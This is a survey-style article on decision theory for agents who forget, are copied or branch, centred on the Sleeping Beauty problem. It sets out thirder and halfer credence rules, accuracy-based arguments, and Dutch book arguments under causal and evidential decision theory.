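# Decision theory for agents who forget, are copied, or branch

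## The problem and the terms it needs

Decision theorists usually assume that an agent knows who she is, what time it is and how often she will have to choose. That assumption fails in some problems. An agent may forget that she has already chosen, or someone may make an exact copy of her who faces the same choice. She then cannot tell how many times the choice will come up or which of the choosers she is. Philosophers, game theorists and physicists have written about such problems, mostly using small invented cases. They disagree about what a reasonable person should believe in these cases and what she should do.

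### Three cases

The best-known case is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) put in its standard form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put a woman to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking. She knows all of this beforehand. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads? Elga pointed out that the drug need not exist, as long as she believes the set-up is as described.

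An agent can get into this position by being copied as well as by forgetting. Suppose a machine scans a sleeping man and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands Heads, the machine does nothing more. If it lands Tails, the machine builds a second man with an identical body and the same memories in an identical room next door. Anyone who wakes up the next morning cannot tell whether he is the only man, the original of two, or the new one. A copy, in this sense, is any of several people within a single world who continue from one person or are identical to him. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, discussed a similar case without the coin. Dr. Evil learns that a duplicate of him now exists, and Elga argued that he should think it exactly as likely that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil. The coin adds uncertainty about how many men there are.

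The last case comes from physics. A physicist can prepare a particle so that a measurement of its spin has an even chance of giving "up" or "down". On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, the world then divides into two branches, one for each result, and a successor of the physicist lives in each. Before she looks at the dial, a successor may know everything about how the world has developed and still not know which branch she is in. *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) replaces Beauty's coin with a measurement like this. All three awakenings then take place, one in the first branch and two in the second, and unlike the coin toss, the measurement has no single result.

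These cases raise three questions. What should the agent believe when she wakes up, or when she finds that she might be the copy? What should she do, and in particular, should she follow the plan she would have made before any of it started? And should someone about to split into several successors treat the split like an ordinary coin toss?

To illustrate the last question, suppose a machine will copy a woman tonight, and one of her two successors will wake in a red room and the other in a green one. She knows everything that will happen, so it is not obvious that "I shall wake in the red room" describes a chance event, or that she should give it a probability of one half. Now suppose the machine first tosses a coin, then puts both successors in red rooms on Heads and both in green rooms on Tails. The coin toss is a pre-split chance, meaning that it is settled before the copying and all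 the successors share its outcome. A successor who wakes with her eyes shut might well think red and green equally likely under either arrangement. But if everyone in a red room receives $100, the total payout is $100 under the first arrangement and either $200 or nothing under the second.

### Where the problem came from

Arnold Zuboff, an American philosopher who taught at University College London, devised early examples in unpublished work of the 1980s. In his versions, a coin toss determined whether a sleeper would wake on every day of a very long period or on only one day of it. Robert Stalnaker learned of such examples from Zuboff's work and gave the Sleeping Beauty problem its name. In game theory, Kuhn had distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but most of his successors left imperfect recall out of their theory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) returned to it in *On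 the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. Their main example was a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed an exit, and their fifth has the structure of Sleeping Beauty. They stated two rules of belief for the fifth example, one giving 1/3 and the other 1/2, and said they had no firm view about which was right. Elga took up that example in 2000 and argued for 1/3, and David Lewis replied the next year in favour of 1/2. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), Winkler estimated that there were about a hundred articles on the problem and judged that 1/3 had become the dominant view. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, offered a new argument against 1/2 that starts from principles Lewis's followers accept.

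Some of the cases are realistic. Piccione and Rubinstein noted an older interpretation in which the forgetful agent is an organisation whose employees share one set of instructions and don't know what their colleagues have done. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) adds the examples of software that must delete private data after using it and a single program that runs on many phones that don't communicate with each other.

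### Beliefs about where one is

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks there is a 70% chance of rain. Most credences are about what the world is like, but a self-locating belief is about who, when or where one is within it. For example, a passenger who wakes on a night train with a complete timetable but no watch can know where the train will be at every minute of the night and still not know where it is now.

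Philosophers make the distinction exact with centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked person and time. If the coin lands Tails, Beauty's Monday and Tuesday wakings are two different centres in the same possible world. If she already knew that the coin had landed Tails, she would learn nothing new about how it fell by finding out which centre was hers.

A decision point is an occasion on which the agent, or a copy of her, has to choose. A shopper who turns down a carrier bag at three tills has passed three decision points, even if she gave none of them any thought. An awakening is a decision point when Beauty has something to decide, and we can conveniently count awakenings the same way for questions of belief. Game theorists group the decision points that an agent cannot tell apart into an "information set". They require her to follow the same rule at all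 of them, since she has no way to apply different rules. The rule may let her toss a private coin at each point, so her choices can still differ.

### The two rules for credence

Each possible world $w$ has a probability $P(w)$ before the experiment begins and contains $n(w)$ decision points that fit everything the agent can now see and remember. The two main rules differ in how they treat $n(w)$.

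Thirding weights each world by its prior probability times the number of such points in it:

$$Cr_{\text{third}}(w)=\frac{P(w)\,n(w)}{\sum_v P(v)\,n(v)}$$

An everyday analogue is a passenger who asks whether her bus is a crowded one, and considers that crowded buses carry more of the passengers who could be asking. In Sleeping Beauty, each side of the coin has prior probability 1/2, and the number of awakenings, $n$, is 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails. Heads therefore gets 1/2 divided by 3/2, which is 1/3, and each of the three possible awakenings also gets 1/3.

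Halfing keeps the prior probabilities of the worlds that the evidence leaves open, and only rescales them so that they add up to one:

$$Cr_{\text{half}}(w)=\frac{P(w)}{\sum_{v:\,n(v)>0}P(v)}\quad\text{if } n(w)>0,\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

It then divides each world's share equally among the $n(w)$ points in it. Heads keeps its 1/2, and the two awakenings after Tails get 1/4 each. Similarly, if someone receives a letter from an unknown relative, and either a large or a small family was sure to send one letter, this reasoning does not make the large family more likely just because more of its members could have written.

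The names "thirding" and "halfing" come from this one example and can mislead. If Tails meant 999 awakenings, thirding would give Heads a credence of 1/1000, while halfing would still give it 1/2. Halfing also doesn't always keep the prior unchanged. Suppose the researchers toss two coins and never wake the sleeper if both land Heads, wake her once if the coins differ, and wake her three times if both land Tails. When she wakes, she can rule out two Heads under either rule.

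| Result | Prior | Awakenings | Thirding | Halfing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Heads | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Two Tails | 1/4 | 3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |

Both rules divide credence equally between indistinguishable points within a world. They differ only in how they compare worlds with different numbers of points. If every remaining world has the same number of points, $n$ cancels and the rules give the same credences.

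The denominator of the thirding formula looks like the one in Bayes' theorem, but it is the expected number of decision points and can exceed one. In Sleeping Beauty it is 1.5. Piccione and Rubinstein called thirding beliefs "consistent" and warned that the resemblance to Bayes' theorem is only notational. They called halfing beliefs "Z-consistent", where Z is the set of complete histories. Tewolde and colleagues give both rules in a form that also covers cases where the agent's choices affect how many decision points she reaches. $P(w)$ is then the probability of $w$ given that she follows a particular plan, so changing the plan can change her credences. In discussions of observers in general, thirding is called the self-indication assumption. Halfing is related to the self-sampling assumption, whose results also depend on which other observers one includes in one's own class.

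Halfers, who support 1/2, also disagree about what Beauty's credence in Heads should be once she learns that it is Monday. A Lewisian halfer rules out Tuesday and rescales the remaining credences. Heads had 1/2 and Monday-after-Tails had 1/4, so her credence in Heads rises to 2/3. A double halfer applies the halfing formula again, and Heads stays at 1/2 because there is one Monday awakening on each side of the coin. For a thirder, rescaling and reapplying the thirding formula both raise the credence in Heads from 1/3 to 1/2.

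### Choosing, and planning to choose

An agent needs both credences and a theory of choice to decide what to do. Under causal decision theory, she should pick the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what she does at other decision points. A citizen reasons causally if she stays at home on election day because her one ballot will not change the result. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should pick the act that would be the best news, including what it indicates about her choices elsewhere. The citizen's neighbour reasons evidentially if he votes because his voting is a sign that many people like him are voting too.

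The difference is especially clear for forgetful agents, because the people "like her" include herself on another day. Suppose researchers are certain to wake a woman twice, with the drug in between, and each time she must press a red or a green button. She wins $10 if she presses red both times, $1 if she presses green both times, and nothing if she mixes them. Suppose also that she expects to press green. On the causal theory, switching to red now would leave the other press green and lose her $1, so she should stay with green. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses this form of the causal test, in which the agent calculates the gain from a change by assuming that she plays as before at all other points. On the evidential theory, pressing red now is a sign that she presses red on the other day too, which makes red worth $10. The causal theory also supports pressing red if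 that is what she already expects to do.

On the evening before, she would have chosen the plan of always pressing red. That is the ex ante optimal policy, the rule for choosing with the highest expected value as judged before the chance event and before any forgetting or copying. For agents who never forget, it hardly matters whether they plan in advance or decide as they go, since the best plan still looks best at every later step. Piccione and Rubinstein showed that an agent with imperfect recall may want to abandon the best plan on reaching the choice it was made for.

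Updateless choice means following the ex ante optimal policy even after receiving evidence that would change one's credences. Two farmers agree in spring that whoever has the better harvest will cover part of the other's loss. In autumn, the farmer with the better harvest hands over the grain because she promised to, although she now knows that the pact has left her worse off. An updateless agent would hand it over even without a promise, because she judges the act by the policy it belongs to.

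Critics of a belief rule often try to show that it exposes its followers to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss even though the agent finds each one acceptable when offered. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. This test is harder to apply to forgetful agents. Whether Beauty accepts a bet may depend on whether she thinks she is accepting it once or twice, and therefore on her decision theory as well as her credence. The work on this subject cited in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) therefore tests belief rules and decision theories in pairs.

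## Sleeping Beauty: what she should believe on waking

The question is how confident Beauty should be in Heads when she wakes on Monday morning, before anyone tells her the day. Authors agree that she wakes once after Heads and twice after Tails, but they differ on other details. The researchers may toss the coin on Sunday or on Monday night, since they don't need the result before Tuesday. In some versions they tell her later on Monday what day it is. The drug's effect also varies. In Elga's version it erases her memory of each waking, in Lewis's it erases her memory of Monday however the coin lands, and in others it does so only after Tails. Most authors treated this last difference as harmless, but one recent argument for 1/2 depends on it.

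When Beauty wakes, it may be Monday and Heads ($H_1$), Monday and Tails ($T_1$), or Tuesday and Tails ($T_2$). She sleeps through the fourth possibility, Tuesday and Heads ($H_2$).

### Elga's argument, and what each halfer rejects

Elga asked what Beauty should believe if she learned a little more on waking. If she learned that the coin had landed Tails, she would be in $T_1$ or $T_2$, which feel the same, so she should think them equally likely. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she would be in $H_1$ or $T_1$. The researchers could wait until that night to toss the coin without affecting the argument, so she should judge it as she would any fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet, and think $H_1$ and $T_1$ equally likely too.

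The argument then needs a rule for working back from what she would believe to what she does believe. Elga relied on ordinary conditioning, in which a person who learns something drops the possibilities it excludes and keeps the others in proportion. If $H_1$ and $T_1$ are equal after she learns the day, they were equal before:

$$P(H_1)=P(T_1)=P(T_2)=\tfrac13$$

Everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in Heads on Sunday is 1/2. Lewis held that only new relevant evidence should change it, and that waking provides none, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once. Her credence in Heads therefore stays at 1/2 when she wakes. He also kept ordinary conditioning, so he accepted that it rises to 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, and rejected the claim that it should then be 1/2.

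That is hard to accept if the toss is still to come. Someone who knows the chance of a future event should normally match her credence to it, unless she has inadmissible evidence, such as a reliable prophecy of the result. A Lewisian has to say that "today is Monday" is inadmissible evidence. Darren Bradley, who defends Lewis, argued that "today is Tuesday" would be inadmissible, since it would prove Tails, and that if one possible answer bears on the coin then so does the other. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, replied that this holds only for someone who starts with no inadmissible evidence. On his view, waking has already given Beauty the information "Monday or Tails", which favours Tails, and learning that it is Monday cancels the effect. But Lewis denied that waking gave her any information about the coin, so this reply will not persuade anyone who agrees with him on that point.

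Double halfers think Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 on waking, as Lewis does, and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, as Elga does. They avoid 1/3 on waking by rejecting ordinary conditioning on facts about one's own place in time. Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* states a general version called the Halfer Rule. Under this rule, Beauty conditions her prior credences only on the strongest claim about the world as a whole that follows from her evidence. When she wakes, that claim is that she wakes at some point in the experiment. When she learns that it is Monday, the claim is that she wakes on Monday. Both were certain whichever way the coin fell, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

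*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) gives a reason to think the double halfer's position is coherent. Elga equated Beauty's credence in Heads *supposing* that it is Monday with her credence on *learning* that it is Monday, but the two can differ. In an example Halpern takes from Thomason, a man thinks his wife is so much cleverer than he is that if she were unfaithful, he would probably never find out. Yet if he learned that she was unfaithful, he would be certain that he had found out. Similarly, a double halfer can put Heads at 2/3 supposing that it is Monday and at 1/2 on learning that it is. The analogy is loose, though, because the husband's credences differ only because they are about whether he finds out, whereas Beauty's are about a coin.

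Ackermans raises a related objection. Conditioning obviously fails for a belief such as "it is 12:05", which was false at noon. But if Beauty wonders at one o'clock whether today is Monday and hears the answer at five past, she knows that the answer has not changed. This looks like an ordinary case of finding something out. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, adds that halfers disagree about how to extend their position to other examples. He directs his counterexample at the Halfer Rule because it is one of the few complete versions of that position.

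A rarer kind of halfer rejects the claim about Tails. On Sunday, Beauty was sure that her next waking would be on Monday. If she updates as someone with a sound memory would, she wakes certain that it is Monday and leaves Heads at 1/2. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, calls this "steadfast halfing" and rejects it because, if the coin landed Tails, she would wake on Tuesday just as certain that it was Monday. Halpern notes that this is also the only way to keep Heads at 1/2 while making $H_1$ and $T_1$ equal, since that leaves nothing for $T_2$.

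| Position | Heads on waking | Monday on waking | Heads after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Steadfast halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Thirding has odd results when the numbers are larger, even though the thirder's row looks the most natural. Halpern imagines a coin with a 99% chance of Heads, and 9,900 wakings if it lands Tails. If Beauty is a thirder, she goes to sleep almost certain of Heads and wakes up 99% certain of Tails, although she knew that she would wake either way. Builes reports a cosmological case from Hannes Leitgeb, in which an early quantum event with even chances determines whether the universe expands forever or repeats its history endlessly. Leitgeb argued that a thirder should be certain that the universe repeats, and would be for any nonzero chance of repetition.

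### Why ordinary conditioning gives no agreed answer

Conditioning starts with a fixed list of possibilities and removes those the evidence rules out. Beauty's list changes between Sunday and her waking. On Sunday she knew that "Today is Monday" was false, but on waking she doesn't know whether it is true, so she cannot get her new credences just by crossing out old possibilities.

Economists had mostly attributed the difficulty to forgetting. Halpern argues that it has more to do with not knowing the time, and shows this by retelling the story without the drug. In this version, a woman has no sense of time passing, and the researchers end the experiment after one round if the coin lands Heads and after two if it lands Tails. She forgets nothing, but she can't tell the first round from the second, so she faces the same three possibilities as Beauty. Someone who forgets how a coin landed but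 can see a clock is in a different position. Her credence in Heads may drop from 1 to 1/2, which is not conditioning either. But thirding and halfing can differ only if she is unsure of the time, and here they agree because each possible history contains only one moment that she could be in.

Halpern also shows that halfing preserves more of the standard theory than thirding does. For an agent who never forgets, with or without a clock, halfing credences about the coin change only by conditioning. They also satisfy a version of Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, on which a person's credence now should lie within the range of credences she might have later. Thirding violates this principle, because Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 on Sunday even though she knows it will be 1/3 on Monday whatever happens. A thirder can answer that Beauty has no reason on Sunday to defer to her later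 self, who will have lost track of the time. Halpern concludes that our intuitions about updating come from cases with a clock and are poor guides in other cases. Repeating the experiment does not settle the matter, because Heads comes up in half of the trials but precedes only a third of the wakings. Bets do not settle it either, because they also require a choice between counting trials and counting wakings.

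In *Sleeping Beauty's Credences*, Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues (2016) kept ordinary conditioning, left out self-locating beliefs, and found that the two answers follow from different probability models of the experiment. As Ackermans describes their approach, Beauty's new evidence is that she has some particular experience on Monday or Tuesday. That is a fact about the world, so she can condition her Sunday credences on it.

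A short calculation shows how the answer can then vary. Suppose that a fly may land on the lamp when she wakes, with probability $p$ at each waking, independently of the other. After Heads there is one opportunity for this to happen, and after Tails there are two. Her credence in Heads when she sees the fly is

$$\frac{p}{p+(2p-p^2)}=\frac{1}{3-p}$$

This is close to 1/3 if the experience is very unlikely, and 1/2 if the experience is certain. It is also 1/2 for any $p$ if Tuesday exactly replays Monday, since the second waking then gives the fly no further opportunity. Michael Titelbaum's variant, Technicolor Beauty, exploits a similar effect. In it, a friend leaves Beauty red paper on one day and blue on the other, with a die roll settling the order. So on this approach the answer depends heavily on how literally one takes the stipulation that the two wakings are identical. Ackermans objects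 that the model omits Beauty's knowledge that the researchers have woken her *today*.

### The most accurate belief to wake up with

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports Heads to degree 1/3, since what she knows about the set-up favours none of the four combinations of day and result, and her being awake rules out $H_2$. He nevertheless thinks she should wake up with a credence of 1/2 in Heads.

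He reaches this conclusion by asking which way of updating can be expected, on Sunday, to make Beauty's later beliefs most accurate. For someone who will not lose information, the best way is a form of conditioning that allows for the passage of time. Beauty may lose information, so she needs a fallback. Whatever credence she is disposed to wake up with, she will have it once after Heads and twice after Tails, so the best credence depends on how the two Tails wakings are counted.

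One common measure, the Brier score, penalises a credence of $h$ in Heads by $(1-h)^2$ if the coin landed Heads and by $h^2$ if it landed Tails. Builes works through both ways of adding up the penalties, following a 2005 paper by Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton:

$$\text{average: }\tfrac12(1-h)^2+\tfrac12 h^2 \qquad\qquad \text{total: }\tfrac12(1-h)^2+\tfrac12\,(h^2+h^2)$$

The average is smallest at $h=1/2$ and the total at $h=1/3$. Accuracy alone therefore can't decide between halfers and thirders.

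Schwarz argues for the average with the case of Fred, whose memory is intact. Tonight a machine will destroy Fred's body and rebuild it on one moon, and if a coin lands Tails, it will also build him on a second moon. If we count by totals, Fred should wake with credence 2/3 in Tails. Schwarz thinks this is wrong because Fred would knowingly move away from his present credence without any evidence about the coin. By the same reasoning, someone who wondered whether the world regularly splits her in two would grow more and more confident that it does. Totals can also favour producing many people with poor beliefs over keeping one person with good ones.

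A convinced thirder may accept the verdict about Fred, since he already gives the same one about Beauty. Ackermans raises the more awkward objection that, if Beauty cares on Sunday about the accuracy of her future beliefs, it is hard to see why her two wakings after Tails should each count for only half as much. The deeper disagreement is over evidentialism, the view that people should match their beliefs to their present evidence. Schwarz rejects it and holds that people's earlier beliefs constrain them too. But he concedes that the evidence supports 1/3, which for an evidentialist settles the question.

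Builes also prefers the average, but for nearly the opposite reason. He starts from time-slice rationality, the thesis that what a person should believe now doesn't depend directly on what she believes at other times, and that she should treat her past and future selves as she treats other people. He compares Beauty with a woman who wakes once, on Monday, and whose exact duplicate wakes on Tuesday if the coin lands Tails. If each woman tries to minimise her own total inaccuracy, the answer is 1/2, because each wakes only once. The same rule gives 1/3 for the original Beauty. The two cases differ only in whether the Tuesday waker is the same person, which a time-slicer thinks should not matter. A thirder could avoid the problem by adding up the inaccuracy of everyone Beauty might be, whether or not they are the same person. That gives 1/3 in both cases, although Builes would say that she should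 care only about the belief she has now.

Schwarz and Builes disagree again once Beauty learns that it is Monday. Schwarz still evaluates her credence from the standpoint of Sunday, when the Monday waking after Heads had a weight of 1/2 and the Monday waking after Tails, as one of two Tails wakings, had 1/4. Her credence in Heads is then 2/3. Builes averages only over the moments she could now be in. There is one for Heads and one for Tails, so he puts her credence in Heads at 1/2.

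### Beauty dreams

Ackermans tries to refute the Lewisian halfer using only principles the halfer accepts. Suppose that Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming, on both Monday and Tuesday morning, however the coin lands. She can reason perfectly well in the dream but doesn't know which day it is. The drug erases her memory of Monday in either case, so all four possibilities are open to her, including $H_2$ (heads and Tuesday).

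Her credence in Heads during the dream should be 1/2. Her evidence is what it will be when she wakes, minus the fact that the researchers have woken her, and Lewis counted that fact as irrelevant. Since she can't rule out $H_2$, some of this 1/2 belongs to $H_2$, and her dreaming credence in $H_1$, written $P^*(H_1)$, is below 1/2. Then the researchers wake her, which rules out $H_2$. By conditioning,

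$$P(\text{Heads})=\frac{P^*(H_1)}{P^*(H_1)+\tfrac12}<\tfrac12$$

If $P^*(H_1)$ were 0.4, for example, her credence in Heads would fall to about 0.44. If she thinks the two days are equally likely and the day is independent of the coin, then $P^*(H_1)$ is 1/4 and her credence in Heads is exactly 1/3. In the 2024 version, Ackermans argued directly for 1/3 and so needed those further assumptions from the start.

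The dream case avoids two earlier objections to thirders' arguments. Terry Horgan had also given each of the four possibilities 1/4 and then removed $H_2$. Joel Pust objected that a woman who is awake knows she is conscious, and so could never have given $H_2$ any credence. In Cian Dorr's variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days, but after Heads they use a weaker drug, so her memories return after a minute on Tuesday. Bradley replied that Dorr's Beauty could discover that she was in $H_2$, which the original Beauty never can. The dream case avoids Pust's objection because Beauty is conscious in $H_2$, and Bradley's because the researchers let her sleep on, so she never learns that she is in $H_2$.

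A Lewisian might object that Beauty may condition on waking only if she could also have learned that she was asleep, which she couldn't. Ackermans replies with another case. You have no idea which day of June it is. Somebody tosses a coin and, unless today is 1 June, will kill you in five seconds if it lands Heads. If you survive, you should condition on that and be nearly sure of Tails (30/31), even though you could never have learned that you had died. He says the update a Lewisian needs would leave "Heads and 1 June" at 1/2. The comparison isn't exact, because the June case has only one toss. The date of that toss is a fact about the world, so your survival rules out whole worlds. But waking rules out only one of Beauty's two positions in the Heads world, and the dispute is over whether that should change her credence in Heads.

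The Lewisian can also accept the result for a dreaming Beauty and deny that it applies to one who doesn't dream. Ackermans points out that neither Elga nor Lewis said she has no dreams, and that remembering a dream she would have whether the coin landed heads or tails is not evidence about the coin. If equal evidence requires equal credence, the two Beauties must have the same credence in heads. Schwarz rejects that principle. Against a halfer like him, Ackermans argues that a dreamless Beauty can still work out what she would have believed after a dream, and asks why she shouldn't adopt that credence if it is more rational. This argument has some force, but it assumes that the dreamer's credence is better for both Beauties and not just right for someone who updates in two stages. Ackermans accepts that the argument does not apply to double halfers, because they don't condition on facts of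 this kind.

### Does the drug matter?

In Schwarz's version of the problem, Beauty loses her memory of Monday only after Tails. This assumption blocks the dreaming argument, because after Heads she would remember Monday in her Tuesday dream and could rule out $H_2$. Ackermans shows that Schwarz's own argument also depends on it.

Schwarz averages over all the later moments at which Beauty's beliefs come directly from Sunday's. After Heads, his version has only one such moment, Monday morning. In Lewis's version the drug erases Monday after Heads as well, so when Beauty wakes on Wednesday her last memory is again of Sunday. On Ackermans's reading, Wednesday then counts as a second successor of Sunday. The weight of $H_1$ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the same as $T_1$ and $T_2$, and Schwarz's rule gives 1/3 for Heads. In Elga's version, Wednesday is added after both Heads and Tails, and the weights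 of $H_1$, $T_1$ and $T_2$ become 1/4, 1/6 and 1/6.

| Version | Waking erased | Heads, by Schwarz's average | Heads, by Ackermans's revised average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Monday | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Elga | Monday, and Tuesday after Tails | 3/7 | 1/2 |
| Schwarz | Monday, only after Tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |

It is strange that Beauty's credence on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday, and the result is stranger still in a further case. Suppose that Tails means a million wakings, with her memory erased after each, but that from the third day on she learns the date as soon as she wakes. Monday and Tuesday are as before. Schwarz's rule now makes her 99.9998% confident of Heads on Monday, because the average spreads the weight of Tails over a million days, and she can rule out all but the first two.

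To repair the halfer position, Ackermans proposes averaging only over moments that Beauty can't tell apart. This restores 1/2 in every version and 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday. It also gives the Lewisian a principled way to treat dreamers differently, since the revised rule yields 1/3 for a Beauty who dreams. He then argues that the repair fails because, if accuracy is what matters, Beauty should also care on Sunday about how accurate she will be after hearing that it is Monday. When he gives both stages equal weight and uses the Brier score, the best credence in Heads on waking is about 0.42. The figure depends on the score and the weights, and a halfer could insist that only the first stage counts.

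Even with that defence, the revised rule would make Beauty's credence in Heads on Monday depend on when she learns the day. If she learns it the moment she wakes, no two of her wakings are alike, so there is nothing to average and her credence is 1/2. If she learns it five minutes later, her credence is 2/3. Schwarz had also obtained 2/3 for a Beauty who learns the day at once, but only by averaging over moments with different evidence, which is what produces the absurd result with a million wakings. He says he has no general rule for which later moments should count.

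## Sleeping Beauty offered bets

We can also compare halfers and thirders by the money they would lose if they bet according to their credences. In *Beauty and the Bets*, Hitchcock (2004) argued for 1/3 with a Dutch book that costs a halfer money however the coin lands.

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

On Sunday evening, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins her 15 dollars if the coin lands Tails and loses her 15 if it lands Heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her another bet, which wins 10 on Heads and loses 10 on Tails. She knows this in advance.

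| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The Sunday bet is fair, since her credence in Heads is then 1/2. If it is still 1/2 when she wakes, the waking bet seems fair too. The bookmaker can add a few cents to each bet, so that she prefers to accept, and still take nearly 5 dollars from her. A thirder would refuse the waking bet, because its expected value is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.33 dollars.

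A sure loss counts against Beauty only if the bookmaker uses no information that she lacks. Hitchcock therefore had him sleep through the experiment under the same conditions as Beauty, so that he makes the same offer whenever they wake. Without this restriction, he could guarantee a loss for a thirder too. Suppose that on Sunday she makes an even bet of 15 on Heads, and that on Monday, but not on Tuesday, he offers her a bet that wins 10 on Tails and loses 20 on Heads. The second bet looks fair to her because her credence in Heads is 1/3, but the two bets together lose 5 whichever way the coin lands.

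Halpern proposed a Dutch book like this against thirders, and Briggs (2010) explains in *Putting a Value on Beauty* why it fails. If Beauty knows that the bookmaker comes only on Monday, she can infer from his visit that it is Monday, so her credence in Heads rises to 1/2 and she refuses the bet. If he also comes on Tuesday, she wins the bet twice when the coin lands Tails and ends up 5 ahead.

### Why only some halfers accept

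A halfer who follows causal decision theory accepts Hitchcock's waking bet. She holds fixed her choice at any other waking, so a bet on the other day adds the same gain or loss whatever she does now and drops out of the comparison. She is left with

$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac12\times 10=0$$

and the extra few cents make accepting the better choice.

A halfer who follows evidential decision theory refuses. Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, had made this point before Hitchcock published his argument. Beauty's two wakings after Tails feel exactly alike, so she expects to decide the same way at both. Accepting now is therefore a sign that, if the coin landed Tails, she accepts twice and loses 20:

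$$\tfrac12\times 10-\tfrac12\times 20=-5$$

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, also doubted Hitchcock's argument and offered a replacement. In their version, Beauty learns that it is Monday before the bookmaker offers the second bet. A Lewisian halfer then has a credence of 2/3 in Heads, so she regards a bet that wins 10 on Heads and loses 20 on Tails as fair. If she has also taken Hitchcock's Sunday bet, she loses 5 in total whether the coin lands Heads or Tails. She makes the Monday bet only once, so causal and evidential decision theory agree that she should take it.

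Draper and Pust presented this as an argument for 1/3, but it doesn't work against double halfers. Double halfers and thirders both have a credence of 1/2 in Heads once they know the day, so they refuse the bet.

### A thirder who counts Tuesday twice

Evidential theory gets a thirder into trouble with a different pair of bets. Suppose that at each waking the bookmaker offers a bet that wins 1 on Tails and loses 3 on Heads. On Sunday, Beauty would see that always accepting it was a bad plan, since she would win only 2 in total after Tails and lose 3 after Heads. But on waking, an evidential thirder has a credence of 2/3 in Tails and also expects to win twice if she is right:

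$$\tfrac23\times 2-\tfrac13\times 3=\tfrac13$$

She accepts, and the bookmaker can then exploit her by adding an even-money bet of 2.5 on Heads on Sunday. If the coin lands Heads, she wins 2.5 and loses 3. If it lands Tails, she loses 2.5 and wins 2. She loses 0.5 overall either way. Briggs, who devised this kind of Dutch book, used larger stakes, with 15 on Sunday and a risk of 20 to win 5 at each waking.

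The evidential thirder counts the Tuesday waking both in her credence and when she adds up her winnings. A causal thirder counts it only in her credence, so she values the waking bet at 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3 and refuses it.

The four possible combinations can be compared using a bet that wins $a$ on Heads and loses $b$ on Tails at each waking.

| Beauty's view | Credence in Tails | Loss she counts on Tails | Accepts if |
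|---|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | $b$ | $a>b$ |
| Evidential halfer | 1/2 | $2b$ | $a>2b$ |
| Causal thirder | 2/3 | $b$ | $a>2b$ |
| Evidential thirder | 2/3 | $2b$ | $a>4b$ |

On Sunday, she would want to always accept the bet only if $a$ were more than $2b$. When they wake, the evidential halfer and the causal thirder both accept under that same condition. The causal halfer is too willing to bet on Heads, and the evidential thirder is too willing to bet on Tails.

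### Briggs's equivalence

Briggs proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers accept the same bets in other problems of this kind too. Let $x(w)$ be the net payout of a single bet in world $w$, and let $P(w)$ and $n(w)$ be, as before, the probability of that world and the number of decision points in it that fit her evidence. The causal thirder accepts if the condition on the first line holds, and the evidential halfer if the condition on the second line holds:

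$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)\,n(w)}{\sum_v P(v)\,n(v)}\;x(w)>0$$

$$\sum_w P(w)\,\bigl[n(w)\,x(w)\bigr]>0$$

The denominator in the first line is positive and the same for every world, so multiplying by it turns the first condition into the second. The causal thirder gets the factor $n(w)$ from her credence, and the evidential halfer gets it from the number of times she expects to make the bet.

The second line is also the total gain Beauty would expect on Sunday from always accepting. In Sleeping Beauty, this explains why a bookmaker cannot exploit either of them. Every bet they accept has a positive expected value by their Sunday probabilities, counting all the times they make it. Any collection of such bets also has a positive expected value, so it cannot lose money in every world. Briggs's own proof, which is more general, compares Beauty with an imaginary person who bets only once in each world.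 It uses Teller's 1973 result that nobody can make a Dutch book against such a person if she updates by conditioning.

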